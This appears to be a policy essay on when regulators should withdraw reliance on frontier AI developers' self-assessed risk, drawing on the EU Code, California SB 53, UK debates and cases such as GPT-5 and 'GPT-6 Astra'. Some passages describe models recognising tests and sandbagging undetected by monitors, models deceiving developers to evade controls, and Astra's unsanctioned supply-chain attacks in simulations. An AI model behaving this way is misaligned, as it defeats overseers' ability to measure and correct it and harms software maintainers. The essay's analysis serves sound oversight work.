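# Triggers for revoking a frontier AI developer's permission to assess its own risks

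## What it means to rely on a developer's own risk assessment

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control. They use the results to decide whether to release it and with what protections. Some public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also run tests, but release usually depends on the developer's own judgement.

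When a developer assesses its own risks, regulators and the public depend on the competence and honesty of the company they are meant to watch. A regulator might have reason to stop relying on the developer if a dangerous capability it had judged absent surfaces after release, if a serious incident occurs, if an auditor reports adverse findings, or if its test methods change from one model to the next or can't be reproduced by anyone else. How much each of these proves, and how quickly a regulator should act on it, depends first on what developers' assessments consist of and which decisions rely on them.

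### What a self-assessment contains

In a self-assessment, a developer judges a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains, then uses that judgement to decide what it must do. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) publicly describes such an assessment in detail. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the EU AI Act.

The assessment starts with capability tests. Developers give the model question sets and practical tasks, have people attack it, and sometimes run uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and much of the effort goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools,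 memory and repeated attempts. Signatories of the Code commit to matching the elicitation a realistic misuser could achieve and to guarding against models that deliberately underperform in tests.

In safeguard tests, developers check whether a protection such as a filter or a trained refusal works as planned, whether attackers have already got round it, and how likely it is to weaken later. The more a model's safety depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly developers should test it. If a model is acceptable only because it refuses certain requests, developers need to test those refusals rigorously under attack.

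Signatories then draw a conclusion about risk. For the four risks the Code singles out (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation), they set measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. An assessment under the Code therefore always includes an absence claim, which is a developer's statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability or stays below a set threshold. If the developer judged a capability absent when the model had it, the error is a missed capability. The risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". Signatories add a safety margin for uncertainty, write a justification for why the risk is acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

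This conclusion determines whether development continues, whether the model goes on sale, how strong its safeguards must be, and whether the company should restrict or recall a model already in use. It also affects how much outside scrutiny the model gets. A signatory that judges its new model no riskier than an older one may skip independent evaluation, which might have caught an error in that judgment.

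### Reliance and the permission to self-assess

A regulator relies on a developer's self-assessment when she accepts it without repeating the work. Reliance can be tacit. A regulator who receives a report, files it and lets the release go ahead has relied on the report, whether or not a statute required her to. A permission is an explicit, conditional grant of reliance that the regulator can withdraw. Without one, a regulator who loses confidence in a developer has nothing to revoke and must use another measure, such as a fine or an order against a particular model.

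A ground is a kind of reason for withdrawing reliance, such as a serious incident. A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, leads to a stated consequence. For example, "missed capabilities" would be a ground, and "two missed capabilities within twelve months suspend the permission" would be a trigger. The three possible consequences, from mildest to most severe, are review, suspension and revocation. In a review, the regulator re-examines reliance. Suspension halts reliance temporarily, and revocation ends it until the regulator grants it again. If the rules let an official decline to apply the prescribed consequence, a recorded decision to do so is an override. None of these consequences by itself takes a model off the market. A developer that lost permission to assess its own risks could keep selling its model if someone else assessed them.

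The idea comes from banking. Banks must hold capital against losses, and in 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, made it possible for banks to calculate part of that requirement with their own risk models instead of a standard formula. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to do this and must keep showing that its model works, partly by comparing predicted losses with actual losses. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a supervisor can require a bank that no longer meets the conditions to present a plan for restoring compliance, and can revoke the permission if the plan looks unlikely to succeed. The bank then returns to the standard formula and continues trading. The analogy to AI is imperfect because frontier AI has no agreed standard assessment to fall back on, and because a trading model's predictions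 can be checked every day, while a claim that an AI model lacks dangerous biological weapons capabilities may go untested for years.

### How near present law comes

Several jurisdictions leave frontier developers to assess their own risks, with some means of checking on them. None is known to grant this as a formal permission that a regulator could later withdraw.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident involving a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The company chooses its own capability thresholds, judges whether a model crosses them, and publishes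 a summary of that judgement when it releases the model. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

The reasoning behind the law is called "trust but verify". As the paper of that name (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains, companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or for each failure by a large developer to follow its own framework. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that reasonably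 but wrongly reports a capability as absent has not broken this rule. Even a developer that has paid penalties for false statements still assesses its own next model, because nothing in the statute assigns that task to anyone else.

SB 53 contains one revocable arrangement, which covers incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that declares its intent to follow those rules, and does so, counts as complying with the state's reporting duties. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify. Revocation depends on the federal rules, so a developer's record of assessing its own risks would not affect whether it keeps the benefit.

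California has since created a status much closer to a revocable permission, but for auditors rather than developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. One, SB 813, lets the state designate organisations with proven expertise as Independent Verification Organizations, and requires a state agency to publish procedures for suspending and terminating that designation by 1 May 2027. The other, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, Mondaq points out that the laws do not require developers to obtain an audit as a condition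 of doing business, so a developer can still rely on its own assessment. Newsom also ordered officials to examine, with national experts, whether independent bodies should verify frontier companies' risk assessments and even work on site at their laboratories. That proposal is still under study, and the recommendations were due on 16 November 2026.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). To the extent that these follow SB 53, they also have the developer assess and disclose its own risks, and the state acts on failures of disclosure or conduct.

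The European Union asks developers to show more. The AI Act puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Signing the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance, but adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. By the time a model goes on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report setting out their risk assessment and their reasons for proceeding. The Office supervises these models and can evaluate them itself, but signatories decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether to proceed, without waiting for its approval.

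Even so, one small concession depends on the regulator's view of the developer. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime. This resembles a permission because the office can refuse it to a developer it distrusts, but it affects only a deadline.

Measure 1.3 of the Code contains the nearest thing to an existing list of triggers. Signatories must reassess their safety framework, the document that describes how they manage risk, at least every 12 months. They must do it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or their own adherence to it. The examples of such grounds are:

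- a material change in how they develop models that could foreseeably make the risk from at least one of them unacceptable;
- serious incidents or near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) that involve their models or similar ones and are likely to indicate unacceptable risk;
- a material change in the risk from at least one model, for example because its safeguards have become less effective or its capabilities or tendencies have shifted.

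Each developer applies this list to itself. It decides whether its grounds for concern are reasonable, carries out the reassessment and updates its own framework. The AI Office receives any updated framework within five business days of its confirmation. In the terms defined above, the consequence is a self-review, and the developer remains the assessor however badly that review goes.

The Code also has a lighter regime, which can lapse, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know the model well enough, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A second model counts as similarly safe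 with regard to a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk), and no known differences would make it materially riskier. For that risk, the developer need not commission independent external evaluations or give outside evaluators access to the second model after release.

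A model loses the status when its reference model no longer qualifies as a reference. Suppose a developer exempted a new model because it resembled last year's, and researchers then show that last year's model can do serious harm. The developer has six months either to find another reference model or to put the new model through everything it had skipped. Six months is a long time for a model in wide use, although the general duty to withdraw or restrict a model with unacceptable risk still applies. The Code provides no separate procedure for the AI Office to revoke the status, and it does not list sloppy assessment work as a reason for losing it. The developer loses the exemption for that one model but can still assess the next one itself.

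In the UK, developers cooperate with government safety testing voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, records that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI is not a regulator. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to models before release, or that anyone will act when public and company safety assessments differ. If AISI's testers conclude that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails unless it chooses to give way. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in September that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor stop the release of those they consider unacceptably risky, as ITPro reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety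 law*.

MPs on the business committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services. It also proposes a power to require independent verification of safety claims. This power comes closest to withdrawing reliance on a developer's own assessment, because the others act on models, while this one would let a regulator stop taking a company's word without taking its products off sale.

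### Dangerous models and unreliable assessors

Evidence that a model is dangerous differs from evidence that its assessor is unreliable. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

A developer's testers might discover, before release, that its new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with no human help. If the company reports this, restricts the model to a small group of vetted users and explains what would have to change before it widened access, that is favourable evidence about the company as an assessor, because its tests were capable of finding bad news and it passed the news on. The model is still dangerous, and a regulator may well want tighter controls on it than the company proposes. But revoking the company's permission to assess its own risks on this evidence would be a false alarm, meaning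 that the trigger had fired for a developer whose assessments are reliable. Other companies would also learn that searching thoroughly for dangerous capabilities is bad for business.

A developer could release a small, weak model and correctly state that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, based only on one run of forty multiple-choice questions, without tools and with no record of the settings. No harm would follow and no incident report would be filed. But the developer would have been right by luck, and the same method could produce the same answer for a much stronger model when it was false. A regulator would therefore have good reason to scrutinize how the developer assesses risk, even though the model itself required no action.

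A clean record can mislead. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful developer misses a dangerous capability 5% of the time when it is present, and a careless developer misses it 50% of the time. While models are too weak to have the capability, both developers correctly report that it is absent, so a regulator learns almost nothing from years of such reports about which kind of developer she is dealing with. She learns much more from the first miss. If one developer in ten is careless, the odds that a given developer is careless start at 1 to 9. A miss is ten times as likely from a careless developer, so it moves the odds to 10 to 9. This raises the probability that the developer is careless from 10% to about 53%, which means the developer is still almost as likely to be careful.

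The more dangerous a model is, the more reliable its developer's risk assessments need to be, but the danger doesn't show whether the developer meets that standard. A regulator can reasonably tolerate a mediocre assessor of harmless models and demand much more of a company whose next error could be catastrophic.

Most of the examples in Measure 1.3 of the Code concern the model, either because its risk has changed or because an incident suggests that the risk is unacceptable. Other provisions concern the company doing the assessing. A signatory's Framework assessment must cover any failures to follow its own framework, and the signatory must update its Model Report when developments suggest that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. When it sets its safety margin, it must also allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A signatory with a history of missed capabilities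 should therefore leave a larger margin next time, but it works out the size of that margin itself.

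## Capabilities found after release that the developer had judged absent

When someone finds a dangerous capability that a developer had judged absent, the discovery is evidence about the developer's risk assessments as well as its model. Before acting on that evidence, the regulator needs to know whether the developer's claim was definite enough to be wrong and, if so, why the developer made the error.

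### What an absence claim must specify

A complete claim that a model lacks a capability includes the date, the model version, the capability, and the threshold the model does not reach. It also includes the harness (the software the model runs in) and the elicitation effort, meaning the number of attempts and the amount of help from skilled testers.

The cyberattack section of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model on 7 August 2025, comes close to judging a capability absent. It concludes that GPT-5 "does not meet the threshold for high cyber risk". OpenAI's testers gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and software for running commands. They set it more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string, and let it try each one 16 times. They also gave it 30 tries at attacking each of five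 simulated computer networks from start to finish. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 did not complete any of the five attacks without hints.

If OpenAI had left out the threshold, it could have dismissed any later success as too minor to count. If it had not described the harness, it could have objected that the finder used software its claim did not cover. Without the number of attempts, it could have said that the finder had only made more attempts. Without the date and version, it could have said that the model had changed since. Any of these objections might have been fair, but nobody could have checked them.

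Testing a model with too few attempts can miss a capability. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed all 16 of its attempts on one of the simulated networks. When OpenAI gave it 30 attempts for the GPT-5 report, it succeeded once. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the first result was weak evidence that it lacked the ability. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

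OpenAI noted that its cyber scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because a better harness or better elicitation could raise them. A lower bound cannot by itself show that a model lacks an ability. To claim that it does, the developer has to argue that the scores are too far below the threshold for any realistic misuser to close the gap. Finding the ability after release mostly tests this judgement, since the scores themselves may have been accurate.

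Unlike OpenAI's claim about cyberattacks, a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability can't be proved wrong by a later discovery, because it admits only that the developer's evidence doesn't settle the matter. Such a statement is useful only if it commits the developer to something. In the same GPT-5 report, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as having that capability and switched on the corresponding safeguards. If someone later showed that GPT-5 could do so, OpenAI would already have prepared for it.

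### Why the developer was wrong

A later discovery has at least four possible explanations: the developer's elicitation was weak, better tools appeared after release, the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, or the developer misreported what it knew. These have very different implications about the developer, so a regulator who doesn't ask why the claim failed loses most of the information she could have gained from the failure. With the same hypothetical error rates as before (5% for a careful developer, 50% for a careless one), proof that the claim was wrong when made raises the probability of carelessness from 10% to about 53%. If new tools also overturn a fifth of the claims that were right when made, knowing only that someone found the capability later raises it to about 22%.

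#### Weak elicitation

If elicitation was weak, the model already had the dangerous capability at release and existing methods could have brought it out, but the developer failed to do so. This is evidence about the developer's competence, and its strength depends on how hard the capability was to find.

A change of harness can be enough to hide or reveal a capability. ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model must work out the rules and goals. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing the model, reports scores from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.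 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but if a score of 80% marked a dangerous capability, a developer would have reported it absent at every effort setting with the Standard harness and present at every setting with the adapter. Neither lack of money nor ignorance would excuse the error. The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run, and the adapter relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which compares models from different companies on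 equal terms, but a developer assessing danger needs to know what a capable misuser would get out of the model.

The same effect can create a false discovery. A tester who compares a new result from one harness with an old result from another may credit the model with a gain that came from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

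Safety training can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on laboratory knowledge needed to make biological weapons, below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90.00%. That is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of the questions it refused wrong, but a developer that looked only at the first score could have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge.

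To confirm weak elicitation, a tester can retest the version the developer assessed, using only the tools and methods that existed at release. If the capability appears, the developer could have found it. Whether the developer should have found it depends on how widely available those tools and methods were and how much skill they took to use.

#### Better tools after release

Someone may also build a harness after release that gets more out of the model than anything available before. If the capability disappears when a tester removes everything newer than the model, the developer was right at the time, and the discovery is weak evidence of how well the developer tests.

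New tools don't excuse every missed capability, however. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognise that a risk assessment should cover, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the other software people may build the model into and the computing power available when they run it. They also commit to lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points defined, for example, by time, user access or computing power. If a developer never retests an old model while the tools around it improve, its claim that a capability is absent becomes outdated, even if the original assessment was sound. Such claims should therefore have an expiry date, by which the developer must retest the model or withdraw the claim.

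#### Models that recognise a test

A model may perform worse in a test than in ordinary use because it detects signs that it is being tested. To distinguish this from weak elicitation, testers can change only those signs, for example by presenting the same task as an exam and then as routine work, with the same tools and effort. A difference in performance suggests that the model recognized the test, while one that appears when the tools change suggests weak elicitation. Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but OpenAI's monitors often failed to detect when Astra was underperforming covertly, as OpenAI had instructed it to do.

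If no method available at the time could have detected the behaviour, a single failure of this kind reveals a weakness in the whole field. Revoking one developer's permission would leave the others using the same flawed tests, so the regulator would do better to require new tests from all of them. The regulator has a case against an individual developer if its own logs contained signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and the developer still reported the low score as the limit of the model's ability.

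#### Misreporting

The developer may have found the capability and reported otherwise, or never run the tests it described. Testing the model later can't show this, because honest but weak elicitation would also produce a low score at release and a high one later. The evidence is in the company's test logs, transcripts and report drafts, and in staff testimony. A regulator without access to this evidence may treat a dishonest developer as an incompetent one.

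Developers also make honest mistakes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical ability, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Deliberate misreporting is far more serious, because a regulator cannot rely on a self-assessment, however good the testing, if she cannot trust the developer to report what it found.

### GPT-5 in another company's software

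Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the security firm XBOW published a much more impressive account of the model's hacking ability than OpenAI had. XBOW sells an AI agent that attacks customers' systems to find their weak points. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the agent passed 55% of the company's internal benchmark with a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, and 79% with GPT-5. XBOW then repeated an earlier run against real targets from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to look for flaws, and the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many in the same time. In a single run, it also found 70% of the vulnerabilities the older version had found, while the older version found only 23% of those found with GPT-5.

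XBOW's harness gives the model purpose-built tools and divides the work among specialised agents under a central coordinator. De Moor and Ziegler write that they are "not disputing" OpenAI's assessment, but they also conclude GPT-5 must have much more general cyber expertise than OpenAI's internal tests revealed. Both can be true only if OpenAI's assessment was about GPT-5 in OpenAI's own harness. A claim that the model falls below a danger threshold has to hold wherever people will use it, including inside products like XBOW's.

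Weak elicitation is a more plausible explanation for the difference than new tools, because XBOW had already been running its agent on older models. OpenAI's report offers some support for this. The outside firm Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns per challenge, tried to maximise its performance, and found it better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's earlier model o3, while OpenAI's own tests had found the two roughly equal. On the simulated networks, the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did better than the main reasoning model, and OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the larger model typically stopped sooner. When a larger model does worse than a smaller one because it stops early, testers should push it to continue before they conclude that it can't do the task.

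There are good reasons to discount XBOW's result as proof of a missed capability. The company profits if people believe its software doubles a model's power. It may also want to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since it had early access to GPT-5.5, according to XBOW (2026), which also says the company tests models only inside its own workflows. XBOW's baseline for GPT-5 was Sonnet and Gemini, whereas OpenAI's was o3, which de Moor and Ziegler mention only as a disappointment in their system. The blogger strayvoltage, in *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, suspects that most of the bugs XBOW has found through HackerOne are simple application flaws.

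Most importantly, XBOW didn't test whether GPT-5 crossed OpenAI's High threshold. Pattern Labs, despite getting better results from the model, concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. GPT-5 had solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The evidence suggests that OpenAI underestimated GPT-5's hacking ability, but doesn't establish whether OpenAI placed the model on the wrong side of the High threshold.

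### Disputes over models in 2026

It is unclear how often outside testers find a capability that a developer had judged absent, because no regulator appears to publish a count. Two disputes from 2026 are hard to classify as missed capabilities, although they look like it at first.

On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. This didn't reveal a capability that OpenAI had judged absent, because OpenAI had already declared that Astra could carry out such attacks. The finding concerns what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* argues that such findings undercut OpenAI's portrayal of Astra as far better behaved than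 its predecessor. It also notes that the independent findings were in OpenAI's system card but missing from its launch announcement. The omission is a reason to distrust the announcement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wrongly judged a capability absent.

The other dispute concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. According to onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, the security lab Irregular reported on 26 June that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets and in coordinating attacks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reassuring judgement came from an outside tester, and the unreleased model may have carried out much of the attack. OpenAI itself had rated Sol's cyber capability as High, so it had not claimed that the model was harmless.

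### When a developer raises its own estimate

A badly written trigger would misclassify OpenAI's handling of Astra. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned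 to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

Over the next 25 days OpenAI collected more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The company's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it ideas or guidance. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections on a version that turned out to lack some security features, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*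 (2026), and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

A regulator who withdrew reliance whenever a developer raised its estimate of a model's capability would have punished OpenAI for raising its estimate of Astra's, even though OpenAI had never claimed that Astra lacked Critical capability. Raising the estimate already had drawbacks for the company. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. If the company had also risked losing its permission to assess its own risks, it would have had a reason to stop testing while Astra's capability still looked only High.

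The outside evidence on Astra was weaker than OpenAI's own. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, it would have had less reason to call Astra Critical. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat an outside tester's failure to find a capability as confirming a developer's claim that the model lacks it, unless the tester tried at least as hard as the developer to find it.

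Raising its own estimate is a good sign in a developer, but it doesn't prove that the developer is reliable. OpenAI still decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough, and a frightening rating can serve as advertising for a model's power.

### A trigger for missed capabilities

A workable trigger might read as follows:

*The regulator reviews her reliance on a developer if, within 12 months of a model's release, a second party reproduces a capability that the developer had claimed was absent. The second party must be independent of both the developer and whoever first reported the capability. It must test the version that the developer assessed, with effort comparable to what the developer declared or could reasonably have foreseen from others.*

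Requiring a second party to reproduce the result protects developers from rivals, publicity seekers and companies with something to sell. The second party could be a public body such as AISI or a laboratory that the regulator approves. To reproduce a result like XBOW's, it would need access to the original harness or the skill to build an equivalent, and the regulator might have to make the first finder's cooperation a condition of accepting its report. The 12-month limit matches the longest interval the Code allows between reviews of a developer's safety framework. A longer period would catch more misses, but more of the discoveries would come from tools that didn't exist at release.

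Effort is the hardest term to define. A developer could declare the number of attempts, the computing cost, the hours of skilled work, the tools and any extra training it gave the model. The second party could then match that effort, or use any harness that was on sale or publicly described at release. If the second party could only match the declared effort, a developer could protect itself by testing poorly and accurately declaring how little it had done.

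In the XBOW case, the trigger would not fire on the evidence de Moor and Ziegler published, because it came from a single company with a stake in the outcome, which never measured the model against the High threshold. They did report their results within the time limit, and OpenAI could have foreseen that someone would put GPT-5 into an existing hacking agent, so the results would be a good reason to commission a second party's test against that threshold. In the imagined version of ARC-AGI-3 with a danger line at 80%, the trigger would fire against a developer that had tested only in the Standard harness, provided that a second party reproduced the adapter score. It would not fire on Astra's cyber rating, because OpenAI had not claimed that the capability was absent.

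Astra's biological rating would test the trigger. OpenAI rated the model High and concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It relied on four prediction tasks and set a warning line for each, and Astra reached none of them. Astra scored 0.528 against a line of 0.600 on how well variants of a virus shell will package, 0.40 against 0.60 on mutations in a human protein, and 0.45, the higher of its two scores, against 0.75 on whether bat coronaviruses can enter mammalian cells. Lower scores are better on the fourth task, about the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria, where Astra's better result was 12.58 against a line of 9.40.

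If a second party raised the first score above 0.600 with comparable tools, a review would be fair. OpenAI chose the task and the threshold, and drew its conclusion from the fact that Astra stayed below all four thresholds, so it would have to explain why the conclusion still holds when one score is no longer below its threshold. Astra might still be unable to help anyone design a pathogen, since OpenAI describes its thresholds as preliminary and the tasks as stand-ins for the real danger. A single finding of this kind should lead to nothing more than a review. How many should lead to revoking a developer's permission is a separate question.

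A finding should also not count towards the trigger if the developer discovers its own error after release, tells the regulator and strengthens its safeguards. Otherwise, a developer's safest course would be to stop looking for errors. This exemption should apply only if the developer reported the error before learning of any outside finding, so that it cannot rush out a correction just before an outsider publishes.

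### The objection that vague claims are safer

Revoking permission when a developer's claim is refuted seems to reward developers for making claims that nobody can refute. A company could write that its model "does not appear to pose significant cyber risk in our testing" and keep its permission whatever anyone discovered. Only companies that state their thresholds and describe their tests would risk losing theirs.

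The regulator can discourage vague claims by refusing to accept that a capability is absent unless the developer specifies the capability, threshold, harness, effort, date and expiry date. If a developer leaves one out, the regulator treats it as having made no claim, and the developer must apply the safeguards that would be necessary if the capability were present. OpenAI voluntarily applied such safeguards when it treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence.

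*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, yet each included useful details that the others lacked. A compulsory standard would make every developer supply the same details. Some of these details could help an attacker, so developers could give those to the regulator in confidence and publish the rest.

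A cautious company might respond by saying that it can't rule out any capability. It would then have to apply strong safeguards to weak models, which is expensive and irritates customers, so few companies are likely to do it for long. If one did, the public would be well protected, but the regulator would learn little about which of the company's models were dangerous. The regulator could discourage this by asking for test results even when a developer doesn't claim that a capability is absent.

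## Serious incidents

An incident can expose an error in a developer's risk assessment without anyone retesting the model, but it can also follow a sound assessment. A regulator has to know about the incident to determine which happened, and current law lets developers withhold many revealing incidents.

### What developers must report

Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the kind of harm and starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It then sends a final report within 60 days, with a root cause analysis.

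American state laws use a narrower term, "critical safety incident". In SB 53, the California Legislature limited it to four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
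- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*) has the same four-part definition, and so does Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days of discovery. New York's limit is 72 hours (New York State Legislature, *Section 1422*, 2026), and Illinois has the same limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

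| Event | EU Code | California (15 days), New York and Illinois (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days | Only if the harm is catastrophic, or if access to weights leads to death or injury |
| Death | 10 days | Only if it results from loss of control, access to weights or a catastrophe |
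| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Only bodily injury from loss of control or access to weights, or catastrophic harm |
| Deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Not listed | Yes |
| Near miss | No separate report | Only if it involves such deception |

The states also count their deadlines from different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a slow internal inquiry can postpone the deadline. New York's 72 hours begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating. Illinois uses the same test. Neither the New York rule nor the Illinois rule was in force during the incidents of summer 2026.

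All four sets of rules largely don't cover near misses. A signatory of the Code may have to reassess its own safety framework after one, and it includes any related pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident. If no serious incident follows, it doesn't have to send the AI Office a report.

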